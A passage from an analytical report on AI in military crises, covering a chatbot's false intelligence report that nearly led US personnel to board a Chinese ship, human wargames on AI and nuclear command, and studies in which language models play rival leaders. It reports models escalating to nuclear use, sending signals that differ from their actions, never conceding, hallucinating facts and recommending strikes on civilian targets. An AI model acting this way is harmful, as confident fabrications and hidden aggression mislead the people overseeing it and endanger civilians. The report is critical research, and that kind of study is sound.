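There is almost no evidence on the last branch point. Feng's article calls for cooperation with the United States and quotes Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. This reaction is mild, but it comes from analysts rather than the Chinese government, and the boarding they were reacting to never happened. A diplomatic protest would be a poor indicator because China would protest either way.

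### Changing one assumption at a time

The exercise first follows the reported events. The analyst and the other commands miss the error, later reviewers catch it, and nobody boards the ship. The conclusion from this version is that review stopped the false report before it led to the use of force. Each row below changes one event and leaves the rest as reported.

| Change | Result | Does the conclusion change? |
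|---|---|---|
| The analyst corrects the chatbot | The false report never circulates | No |
| Another command demands independent evidence at once | Preparations never begin | No |
| Nobody takes a closer look before the boarding | US personnel board the ship | Yes |
| The late reviewers ask the same chatbot instead of rereading the intelligence | They probably get the same wrong answer and go ahead | Probably |
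| The boarding party reaches the ship before the reviewers finish | US personnel board the ship | Yes |
| China would answer any boarding with force | Nobody boards, so China has nothing to answer | No |

Americans end up on the ship only in versions of the scenario that disable the late review. The two earlier layers had already failed, so improving them would have saved fuel and reduced worry without changing the outcome. China's likely response doesn't affect whether the review worked, but it does affect how much harm a failure would have done, and therefore how much a planner should spend on preventing one.

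This describes a single run of events. To estimate whether review would stop most false reports over many runs, a planner also needs probabilities. Suppose each of the three layers has an even chance of catching a false report, and their failures are independent. One false report in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) would then lead to a boarding. Removing any one layer would raise this to one in four, so review would still stop most of them.

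The result is much worse if the failures are linked. In the extreme case, whatever fools the analyst also fools everyone else, because they all read the same polished document and none of them opens the original intelligence. Half of the false outputs then lead to a boarding, so the claim that review stops most of them no longer holds. Changing just the assumption that failures are independent worsens the result more than removing a whole layer does.

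Real cases probably fall in between. If each later layer misses 80 per cent of the errors that got past the one before, the share leading to a boarding is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. A military that adds a fourth reviewer who reads the same summary therefore gains less than it expects. It would gain more by having an existing reviewer start from the manifest.

Changing one assumption at a time also misses the way several can fail together in a real crisis. Time pressure in a war can lead an analyst to skip the check and can also leave no time for a late review. Without those two layers, half of the false outputs get through even if the remaining failures are independent.

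A planner should also run a version of the exercise in which the ship really is carrying nuclear parts. Officers who called off every operation would pass the original version because they would never act on a false report, but they would also let every real shipment through. The near-boarding provides no evidence about this second kind of mistake.

### The same mistake without AI

If the analyst had not used a chatbot but had misread the manifest, mistaking an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one, the tree would have the same four branch points. The report would have gone out in the same trusted format to the same commands, and China would have had the same reasons to object to a boarding.

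A very similar case occurred in 1993. American intelligence agencies believed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found no such chemicals. No chatbot was involved, yet the error got past the people who reviewed the intelligence and reached the top of the government. In 2003, a false judgement about Iraqi weapons helped to start a war.

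The Yinhe incident is also the closest thing to a precedent for the last branch point. China protested angrily but did not use force. This supports the restraint branch only slightly, because China had consented to the search and its navy was far weaker then than it is now.

These cases show that this kind of near miss can happen without AI, but AI plausibly still makes a difference in two places. The first is the analyst's own check. People who have worked through a manifest themselves usually know which line they were unsure about, whereas a chatbot can give a confident answer without making clear which intercept it relied on. Writing the report also gives an analyst another chance to notice a weak claim, but here AI also wrote the report. On the other hand, people who have reasoned their way to a mistake can become attached to it, and might doubt a chatbot's answer more readily than their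 own.

The second is volume. Suppose a command's analysts send out one false report a year, and one in eight leads to a boarding. If a chatbot lets them write five times as many reports with the same share of errors, the command can expect five boardings in eight years instead of one. That assumes the reviewers stay just as careful with five times as much to read.

Researchers could measure the first effect by giving analysts the same manifests, letting half the analysts use a chatbot, and counting the false identifications each group passed on. Until someone runs this trial, it is fair to say that AI caused the near miss as a description of what happened, but we can't conclude that the same analyst would have identified the cargo correctly without help.

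The time available may matter more than whether a person or a machine made the mistake. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles and fired at them. Task & Purpose reports that one jet was lost, though its crew ejected, and that a missile came close to the other. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier strike group's first sign of serious trouble came when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as an enemy missile. That observation and the radio call that followed, "Stop shooting at us," came too late to prevent the mistake.

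The cruiser incident only loosely resembles the case of the Chinese ship. The cruiser's crew was identifying fast objects during a campaign in which Houthi forces had fired dozens of missiles, and the crew relied on computers to track them, so even this was not a purely human error. The comparison still suggests why the late review could work in one case and not in the other. A boarding takes time to prepare, and a commander can cancel it until it begins. Once a missile has been launched, a reviewer has seconds at most.

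A late review needs someone with the training to carry it out as well as the time, as the Minab school strike shows. The failures behind the strike reportedly went back years, and someone could have corrected the target data at any point. According to The Decoder, Shanahan believes a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

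### How far one near miss can be taken

The near-boarding shows that the first person to handle a false output may not catch it, but that human review can still work at a later stage, because people did stop the operation. When officials promise a "human in the loop", a planner should therefore ask which human will review the output, at what stage, and with access to which evidence.

The exercise can't show how often this happens. According to the newsletter that Sommer reposted, one of CNN's sources said such hallucinations were not isolated across the intelligence community. Even if that is right, the rate is unknown, because nobody has published how many reports analysts write with AI or how many of those are wrong. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because errors that analysts fix quickly or that nobody finds don't become news. The senators asked investigators to look for undisclosed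 failures in AI-enabled targeting, which could reveal more cases, but to calculate a rate the investigators would also need to count the reports that were right.

The exercise also cannot show whether a boarding would have led to war. The remark that the report "almost started a war" is one unnamed person's judgement, and it rests on an assumption about the branch point with the weakest evidence. Under the independent, even-chance figures above, one false output in 40 would end in violence if one boarding in five met with force, and one in ten would if four boardings in five did. Nothing known about the incident favours either figure, and even an exchange of fire at sea might have stopped well short of war.

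## Exercises played or written by human experts

Nobody can rerun the near-boarding of the Chinese ship with a different analyst, but the organisers of an exercise can give many people the same invented crisis and record what they choose and why. Exercises on military AI range from a one-day workshop to a game with 48 teams. How much each can establish depends mostly on which decisions the players were free to make and whether the organisers had anything to compare those decisions with.

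### Four worlds for nuclear command

The workshop in Washington in April 2025 examined the assumption that AI can enter NC3 without weakening deterrence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and civil society representatives took part. The designers crossed two uncertainties, how far states would integrate AI into NC3 and how strong the international rules would be, to produce four worlds:

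- **AI Stability Zone:** AI is deeply embedded, but almost all nuclear-armed states accept limits, including a ban on AI changing or recommending nuclear target lists.
- **AI Arms Race:** AI is just as widespread, there are no agreed rules, and systems update target lists in real time.
- **Human Controlled Stability:** States keep AI to supporting tasks such as logistics and maintenance.
- **Asymmetric Instability:** The United States and China hold back, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea press ahead.

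Groups considered what each world would mean for strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (revising targets as intelligence arrives). They had 18 questions to work through, including an early one about which eight to ten decisions or events would have to happen by 2030 for their world to emerge.

The published exercise contains the worlds and the questions but no answers, and the descriptions of the worlds already include many of the conclusions. The text on the AI Arms Race, for example, states that AI shortens decision times and raises the risk of pre-emptive strikes, so a group looking for the biggest risks in that world could take them directly from the text. The Institute for Security and Technology also urged participants not to "fight the scenario". That rule is sensible for a one-day meeting, because arguing about the premise would leave less time for discussing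 safeguards, but it also means that the workshop couldn't test whether AI would have the effects described.

The question about 2030 is more useful because it makes a group work out the conditions behind a story. Asking it of the designers' text reveals an assumption they did not list. In both stable worlds, near misses involving AI have frightened governments into restraint. Near misses also happen in Asymmetric Instability, but the states responsible do not change course. Stability in these worlds therefore depends heavily on how governments react to near misses. After the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, the known reaction fell short of restraint, as three senators requested an inquiry.

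A workshop like this can show which safeguards experts would want in several futures, but not which future is coming or whether the safeguards would work.

### A rival whose AI is unknown

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a more controlled design to test the common claim that AI makes crises between nuclear powers more likely to escalate. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes games held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised the fictional Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against the nuclear-armed Purple State.

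The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups. Both received the same briefing, except that only one group's included how far Purple State had integrated AI into its security services. In the first round, players picked three responses to a territorial dispute from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple State's missiles killed about 20 of the ally's troops and four of Green State's advisers. In the third, Purple State struck Green State's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the last two rounds, players chose a military response, decided which part of Purple State's command network to attack and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

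The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of nuclear risk, their choice of targets, the mix of diplomatic, economic and military tools they used at first, or how forceful those first responses were. In the third round, however, players who knew about Purple State's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not chose a heavier conventional attack, which they defended as "escalating to de-escalate".

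CSIS concludes that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own", but the design of its game can't support this. Both groups faced a rival with AI, and the only difference was how much they knew about the rival's AI. Testing the effect of AI itself would require a third group facing a rival without AI, and CSIS recommends adding one in future games.

The sample is also too small for the lack of a difference to be reassuring. If the 29 players were split about evenly between the two groups, the game had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was huge, such as an option chosen by a quarter of one group and three quarters of the other. Players also talked in their groups before choosing, so one persuasive player could have swayed a whole group.

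The one significant difference, in the third round, also calls for caution because CSIS reports six main comparisons. If knowledge of the rival's AI affected none of them, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 26 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual threshold. The third-round result is a good reason to repeat the game with more players, but it is too weak to base a war plan on.

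Purple State followed a script and escalated in every round, whatever the players did. The game therefore shows what experienced people chose, but not whether a different choice would have ended the crisis.

### Casualties, drones and nuclear weapons

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist to study how an enemy might attack NATO's AI. One question was whether military AI could provoke a nuclear response. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes the study, which combined desk research, interviews, a closed workshop of policy experts and scholars, and written scenarios.

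The experts thought an enemy would most likely blind the sensors of reconnaissance craft, feed misleading data to the algorithms, cut undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They judged people more vulnerable than the data, the algorithms or the computing hardware, because people fall for phishing and lose skills they hand over to machines.

The workshop participants then considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones and ranked seven possible responses. Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, came first. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers followed, and participants thought economic sanctions would be too slow to help immediately. The seventh option was a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Participants judged it the least likely and most escalatory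 response, and agreed that using it over NATO territory would be unacceptable. Kunertova concludes that escalation depends much more on an attack's target, damage and casualties than on whether it uses AI.

This is plausible, but the workshop did not test it separately. Every participant considered an AI-enabled attack, so there is no ranking for the same attack by drones with human pilots. In Kunertova's most dangerous scenario, people inside and outside Russia come to see a nuclear pulse as a form of information warfare. The workshop participants met in Washington and judged what NATO should do, so their views are poor evidence of what the Russian government would find acceptable.

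An older game supports the point about casualties. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance a dominant China, and every side had autonomous systems. The researchers had wondered whether anyone would care much if machines destroyed one another. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the study's lead author, Yuna Wong, recalled that the first human deaths raised tensions: "It was a different game after that." Kunertova also cites wargames by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which attacks on large drones were less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft.

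RAND reported two further results that later exercises have revisited. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. That signal works only if the other side understands it, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

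The evidence about speed comes from one game, played before the current generation of AI. No one had seen autonomous forces fight each other, so someone had to decide how quickly the machines in the game would react, and the escalation partly follows from that decision.

### A defensive system that misfires

The largest of these exercises comes from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Its sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024 and drew people from government, the military, industry and academia, according to the archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) analyses the choices of 214 participants in 48 teams.

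The teams play senior American officials in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding a US carrier group near Taiwan, and one has fired on an American helicopter. The group's commander wants to switch on a new AI system that coordinates the ships' defences. The system can either fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. Letting it fire by itself would make the defence 25 to 30 per cent more effective. The president's priorities are, in order, protecting American lives, protecting the ships and avoiding escalation.

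The game examines the assumption that leaders will trust such a system only as far as its testing justifies. The researchers told some randomly chosen teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, and told others 95 to 99 per cent. They also varied whether the crew had basic or thorough training. In the second move, the system has killed Chinese militia members, and teams must respond. Some teams learn that China is claiming control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and others learn that China has called for calm.

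China's behaviour affected what the teams chose, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. The less accurate system could be wrong three times in ten, and the better one no more than once in twenty. If this finding holds outside the game, test results influence leaders less than testers would hope. However, with about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, the researchers could reliably detect only a large shift, such as from 50 to 86 per cent of teams choosing an option. A team that keeps a person in charge of firing may also see less reason to worry about accuracy.

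In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article for the news site Vox, the journalist Keating (2026) describes joining a later version of the exercise in autumn 2025. The players, who included congressional staff and China specialists, took the roles of vice chairs of China's military commission and faced the same decision. Their system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group required human approval before the system could fire, and kept that requirement however dangerous the crisis became. In the scenario, the system still malfunctioned and killed Americans.

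In the American version of the game, the president uses the system and it misfires whatever the team recommends. Keating's remark that his team's cautious approach was "Not cautious enough, as it turned out" therefore isn't evidence that human approval fails. The game can show how people respond to a machine's mistake, but not whether a human check would have prevented one.

Lamparth and colleagues also found that teams were fairly consistent. Of the teams that made aggressive choices in the first move, 94 per cent did so again in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that had started with restraint. The 65 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers count a wide range of choices as aggressive, such as gathering foreign intelligence and, in the first move, having people choose the targets and fire. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective,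 so the figures are better for comparing teams than for judging how warlike people are.

Human players are not always restrained. George Mason University ran its own simulation of a Taiwan Strait conflict in December 2023. The human team at times used aggressive tactics to coerce China, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024).

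Hoover also worked with the Center for a New American Security on a tabletop exercise about uncrewed ships and aircraft in the South China Sea. It tested the belief that safety rules are worthwhile only if China follows them too. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that the expert participants favoured adopting rules unilaterally. Tom Shugart worked out the possible rules, convened the exercise and wrote the report, so the conclusion is hard to separate from his own opinion. He argues by analogy that a careful driver has fewer crashes even among reckless ones. This argument works for collisions, but it is weaker if predictable machines are easier targets for an enemy who wants to strike first.

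### Two wars that one author wrote

In a written scenario, the writer makes every decision that players would otherwise make. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) uses two such scenarios to examine the assumption that nuclear deterrence caps lower-level conflict. The paradox, which Glenn Snyder set out in 1961, is that two states may feel freer to fight small wars because both know that an all-out nuclear war would destroy them. In the dominant interpretation, the "red-line" model, those small wars carry a negligible risk of nuclear war. In the "brinkmanship" model, they always carry some risk, because neither side can fully control what follows.

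Both stories take place around Taiwan in 2030. In the first, the United States and China have each deployed an AI system to advise their leaders, although testing is not complete.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel |
| 07:20 | The American system classes Chinese military movements as a serious threat and recommends a show of force |
| 07:25 | The White House orders an autonomous bomber to fly over the strait |
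| 07:45 | The Chinese system recommends a limited conventional strike on American forces |
| 07:50 | Chinese leaders approve it |
| 07:55 | The American system warns of the strike and recommends a limited nuclear response |

A nuclear exchange follows, and millions die. Human leaders authorise the decisive steps, so both governments could claim to have kept their promises about human control, but China's leaders have only five minutes to consider the advice to strike first.

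The last step in Johnson's story is the weakest. The American system was designed for non-lethal work such as logistics, and Johnson does not explain why it would recommend nuclear weapons or why a president would agree. The outcome depends on this speculation. The story also dates the exchange to December but the collision that triggers it to June, an error that players working through the crisis would probably have noticed.

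In the second story, China invades Taiwan, and Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers disable an American carrier. The United States uses conventional weapons to bomb the base of China's nuclear-armed submarines. China believes its deterrent is under attack, strikes American bases and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii. The bombing is a convincing example of entanglement. But the story begins with a full invasion, so it is a poor test of a claim about low-level conflict.

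Johnson intends the stories to illustrate and evaluate assumptions, not to predict, and admits that such stories can rest on hypotheses that nobody can prove false. Yet he also reports finding support for the brinkmanship model. Because he chose how the stories end, their endings don't support the model in the way an experimental result would. One imaginable path to nuclear war also doesn't refute the red-line model, which holds that the risk is negligible rather than zero.

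The stories are still useful for questioning someone who believes in the cap. A reader who objects that no president would accept the 07:55 recommendation has identified an assumption that their belief depends on, and the questioner can then ask what that assumption is based on.

### What repetition and a control group add

If a workshop team with an AI decision aid ends up using nuclear weapons, the aid may have caused this, but so may an unusually hawkish general on the team or a scenario that pushes almost everyone towards war.

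A control group plays the same crisis without the aid, which shows how much the scenario alone influences the players. If the organisers randomly assign enough teams, hawkish generals will be spread fairly evenly between the two groups. Repeating the exercise then shows whether the difference between the groups is bigger than chance would produce.

Suppose 12 of 20 teams with the aid escalate, compared with 6 of 20 without it. Even if the aid made no difference, randomly splitting these 40 teams into two groups of 20 would produce a gap at least that large about 11 per cent of the time. If 60 of 100 teams escalated with the aid and 30 of 100 without it, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

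This is the core of Rautenbach's case for experimental wargames. He considers the workshop on nuclear command useful, but not experimental in this sense. Kunertova cites an example of what experiments can add. They suggest that players who have low-yield nuclear weapons use them in place of larger ones, but are no more likely to use nuclear weapons at all. A single workshop could hardly show this, because it requires comparing how people act with and without such weapons.

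The main difficulty in repeating a game many times is recruiting enough players. Two hundred teams of five would need 1,000 people, almost five times as many as Lamparth and colleagues studied. Designers also have to simplify a game before they can repeat it so often. Rautenbach responds that chess leaves room for creativity despite its strict rules, but chess players can't go beyond the moves those rules allow, for example by proposing a ceasefire. Organisers could therefore begin with free play, which can reveal options the designers left out, and then use a controlled game to measure how often people choose each one.

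### Who plays, and for what stakes

More teams would not fix the unrepresentative mix of players. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards an American perspective, and CSIS wants more players from other countries. In Keating's session, Washington policy staff played Chinese generals. Their choices show how people in Washington expect China to act, which is useful because some of them would advise on the American response, but those choices are very weak evidence of how China would act.

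The stakes for players are also low. Keating's team, for example, debated war over coffee and bagels. Rautenbach replies that games immerse people more than surveys do, and cites scholars who find that players behave more like their real counterparts than survey respondents do.

Low stakes also distort a comparison between groups less than they distort a single figure. If both groups are bolder than they would be in a real crisis, the difference between them may still be informative. This reasoning fails when the factor being compared matters only under real danger. A captain whose crew could die because of a 30 per cent error rate might pay more attention to it than a player in a conference room would. The finding that accuracy made no difference may therefore reflect the low stakes of the exercise.

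Designers influence games as well as scenario trees. They script dramatic events because players learn little from a crisis that ends quietly. The number of crises that go wrong in these exercises therefore does not indicate how many would go wrong in reality.

A better argument for these games than their realism is that they reveal reasoning that no archive records. In the CSIS game, some players worried that attacking a rival's communications would cut its AI off from new information, leaving its leaders with worse advice just as they decided how to retaliate. Anyone can examine that argument, and it would be just as good if only one player had made it. Small samples are a serious problem for estimating how often people would do something, but not for finding arguments that planners have missed.

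### Where the exercises agree and conflict

Participants in several exercises cared more about deaths and damage than about whether a machine was involved. They also wanted people to stay in charge. Every group in Keating's session insisted on human approval, and the CSIS players generally saw the crisis as a contest between human leaders. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because officials know that human control is the expected answer and they are not under attack when they give it.

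Differences in design explain much of the apparent conflict between the exercises over whether AI causes escalation. AI caused escalation in the RAND game and in Johnson's first story, whereas CSIS and Kunertova conclude that it is not escalatory in itself. The CSIS players could discuss each move, and no machine acted before they had chosen. In the RAND game, the machines escalated in ways that people could not manage. Even if a rival's AI does not make leaders want to use more force, fast machines may still leave them less time to choose restraint.

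The disagreement about secrecy is harder to resolve. Kunertova recommends that NATO "deter by ambiguity" and hide how its most sensitive AI works. But the CSIS players hit harder when they did not know what their rival's AI could do, and the designers of the nuclear workshop made deliberate ambiguity a feature of their AI Arms Race. If the CSIS result holds up, hiding NATO's AI could invite a heavier attack once fighting has begun. But secrecy also makes the systems harder to sabotage, and the CSIS result comes from 29 people. A larger version of the same game would be an inexpensive way to check that result before NATO adopts the policy.

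The exercises have hardly tested one of the most important assumptions, that opponents interpret automated actions correctly. The CSIS players and the Atlantic Council's experts responded to deliberate attacks. The Hoover teams knew that a malfunction had caused the deaths because their own system had misfired. Organisers could test the assumption by changing the Hoover game so that Chinese officials, or the best available stand-ins, learn that an American system has killed Chinese militia members and that Washington calls it an accident. Half the teams would also receive technical records supporting that explanation, and the organisers would count how many teams in each group retaliated.

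## Crises simulated with language models

Some researchers have replaced human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because software can play the same crisis a thousand times in a few days. Recruiting a thousand officials to play it is hard. The model receives a description of the crisis and a role, such as president of a nuclear-armed state, and writes its move. A set of rules, a person or another model determines what happens next.

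### Stand-ins and advisers

Some researchers use a language model as a stand-in for a human leader to learn how people would behave. Others test the model itself, because armed forces may take its advice. The same result means different things for these two purposes.

Suppose a model playing a president uses nuclear weapons in 30 out of 100 runs. This is evidence about presidents only if the model behaves like one, which researchers have to show separately by comparing it with people. An officer deciding whether a headquarters should consult the model needs the test to resemble the job the model would do there, and whether it behaves like a president is irrelevant. Trying to win a game as an invented dictator, for example, is a different task from setting out options for a staff meeting.

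Whether restraint is desirable in a language model also depends on the model's role. An army wants restraint in an adviser, but a model that is too restrained when playing a reckless leader would lead planners to underestimate the danger.

A common objection to these studies is that no government lets a language model decide on nuclear war. AI Frontiers argues that AI systems do not hold the position the studies give them, citing a US law for the 2025 financial year that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions and an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in late 2024. This is a good reason not to read the games as previews of a machine launching missiles. The objection is weaker against studies that test models as advisers, since advice can influence a leader who makes the final decision. The Pentagon is already buying such advice through Thunderforge, which Drinkall (2025)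 describes in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* as a project in which language models are to draft operations plans and wargame possible courses of action, at first for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe.

### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run rival states and scored how much their actions escalated conflict. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, notes that the models acted without human oversight. The study therefore has little bearing on a model whose advice an officer can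 refuse.

Lamparth and colleagues gave models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same Taiwan crisis that 214 human players had faced. According to *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

AI companies have since replaced all of these models, so the 2024 escalation rates are now only of historical interest. But later researchers kept the designs' escalation scores and human comparison, and added opponents that remember past moves, signals that can differ from actions, and many repetitions of each question.

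### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, for *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. One has better technology but weaker conventional forces, while the other has the stronger army and a leader who tolerates risk. The seven crises range from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival. In each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, forecasts the opponent's next move, and then picks a public signal and a private action, which need not match.

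In Payne's simulation, both sides move at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do. In the border crisis between States A and B, State B saw State A's move before choosing its own, so an analyst could solve the game tree by working backwards.

The models choose from 30 options based on an escalation ladder by Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist. Each option has a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models see only the descriptions. Payne counts an action scoring 125 or more as nuclear signalling, 450 or more as use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and 850 or more as a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

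| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are imprecise because each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against a copy of itself. Gemini's 7 per cent represents one appearance, and GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two.

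Total war in both of those games resulted from an accident, not from GPT-5.2's choice. Payne's rules include random accidents, which occasionally replace a chosen action with a more escalatory one. In one game the chosen action was a final nuclear warning, and in the other it was a large nuclear campaign. Only the side that has the accident knows it was one, so the rule could be used to test the assumption that opponents read automated actions correctly, which the games with human players barely examined. Even with the full record, an accident is easy to mistake for a choice. Notes to three of Payne's own quotations say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, although the main text attributes both cases to the accident rule.

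The models also differed in how often their actions matched their signals. Claude's matched 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at intermediate levels 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Gemini's matched only half the time. Payne calls Claude "a calculating hawk" and Gemini "the madman", though 14 appearances are limited evidence for such characterisations.

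### Deadlines and concessions

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the framing of the crisis. In the games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against the other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in all eight appearances and won six of eight games. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. Opponents had treated its earlier restraint as weakness. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

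Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones, so, as he acknowledges, he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. The deadlines therefore may not be what makes the model dangerous. Playing the same crisis with and without a time limit would be an easy way to settle this.

No model conceded anything in more than 650 choices, although the ladder has eight options below zero, starting with a minimal concession. The mildest action chosen was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also be responsible, because every game produced a winner and a player told to compete has little reason to accept a dignified loss. A real government might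 prefer such a loss to a war.

No humans played Payne's game, so it cannot show whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne calls the rates remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders, unlike the models, could have died in the wars they were considering. A comparison with experts playing the same 21 games would be fairer. The study's most useful finding for anyone choosing a model as an adviser is that caution in one kind of crisis did not carry over to another.

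### Comparing models with people

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with students on American graduate programmes. The models received the same briefings and menus of actions that the students had received in four exercises, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one actor, such as China or Qatar, and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round.

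In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. Gemini and Claude matched the students most often, and Grok least often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Solopova and colleagues describe the first-round agreement as moderate and say that the models diverge from people over time.

By the second round, the models agreed with the students about as often as would be expected by chance. Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

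A second group of students might also have made different decisions from the first. The data contain about one human decision for each role and type of action, so it is impossible to tell how often people agree with one another. If two groups of students agreed only 40 per cent of the time, a model that agreed with one of them 54 per cent of the time would be doing very well. The participants were also students rather than ministers, which limits the study's value as a test of how well models imitate leaders.

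The reasons in the models' outputs were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. One of the models was ChatGPT 5.2, from the same generation as the model that turned to nuclear weapons when Payne imposed deadlines. The character of the model alone does not easily explain both results.

### A polite Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game run by George Mason University in November 2025. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, which the report calls 4.0, played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis begins when Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. The game had five turns, and the NATO players had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response.

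Russia, played by the model, kept up steady pressure without open war. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic crude exports and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. The NATO players disagreed over whether to stay assertive or hold back. That disagreement is useful to know about whether or not Moscow would act this way, because an enemy could exploit it.

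The model was less convincing as a stand-in for the Russian government. Russia specialists who reviewed the game found the model too logical and measured. It made no nuclear threats and showed none of the personal bluster they associate with Vladimir Putin. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which told the model to weigh its options with a penalty for escalation. The penalty combined the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The prompt also described Russia's institutions but not Putin's temperament. The absence of nuclear threats in this game is therefore weak evidence about Russia and only slightly better evidence about the model.

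Some of the model's moves were based on errors. It justified a "scientific safety zone" by citing a maritime safety convention that does not provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. Both errors got past a human gamemaster who was checking every output for obvious errors and factual impossibilities. The gamemaster deliberately kept the checks light, but this was still a small example of the failure that nearly put Americans on a Chinese ship.

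Wolfe concludes that AI can be used to assess how an adversary might respond, but one game with no human-played Russia for comparison can't support that conclusion. Reviewers found the behaviour plausible in parts, but a plausible opponent can still act in ways the real adversary would not. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better models would solve the problem. She argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not be enough to capture "how weird people are".

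### Testing the adviser

Studies of models as advisers do not need a human comparison if they have another standard for judging the advice. Drinkall uses the law of war. Attacking civilian objects is illegal whoever recommends it, so a researcher can count violations even when strategists disagree about the best move.

Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90. Drinkall also scored strikes by the civilian casualties they would cause, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A short test would therefore have made the models look safer than they were.

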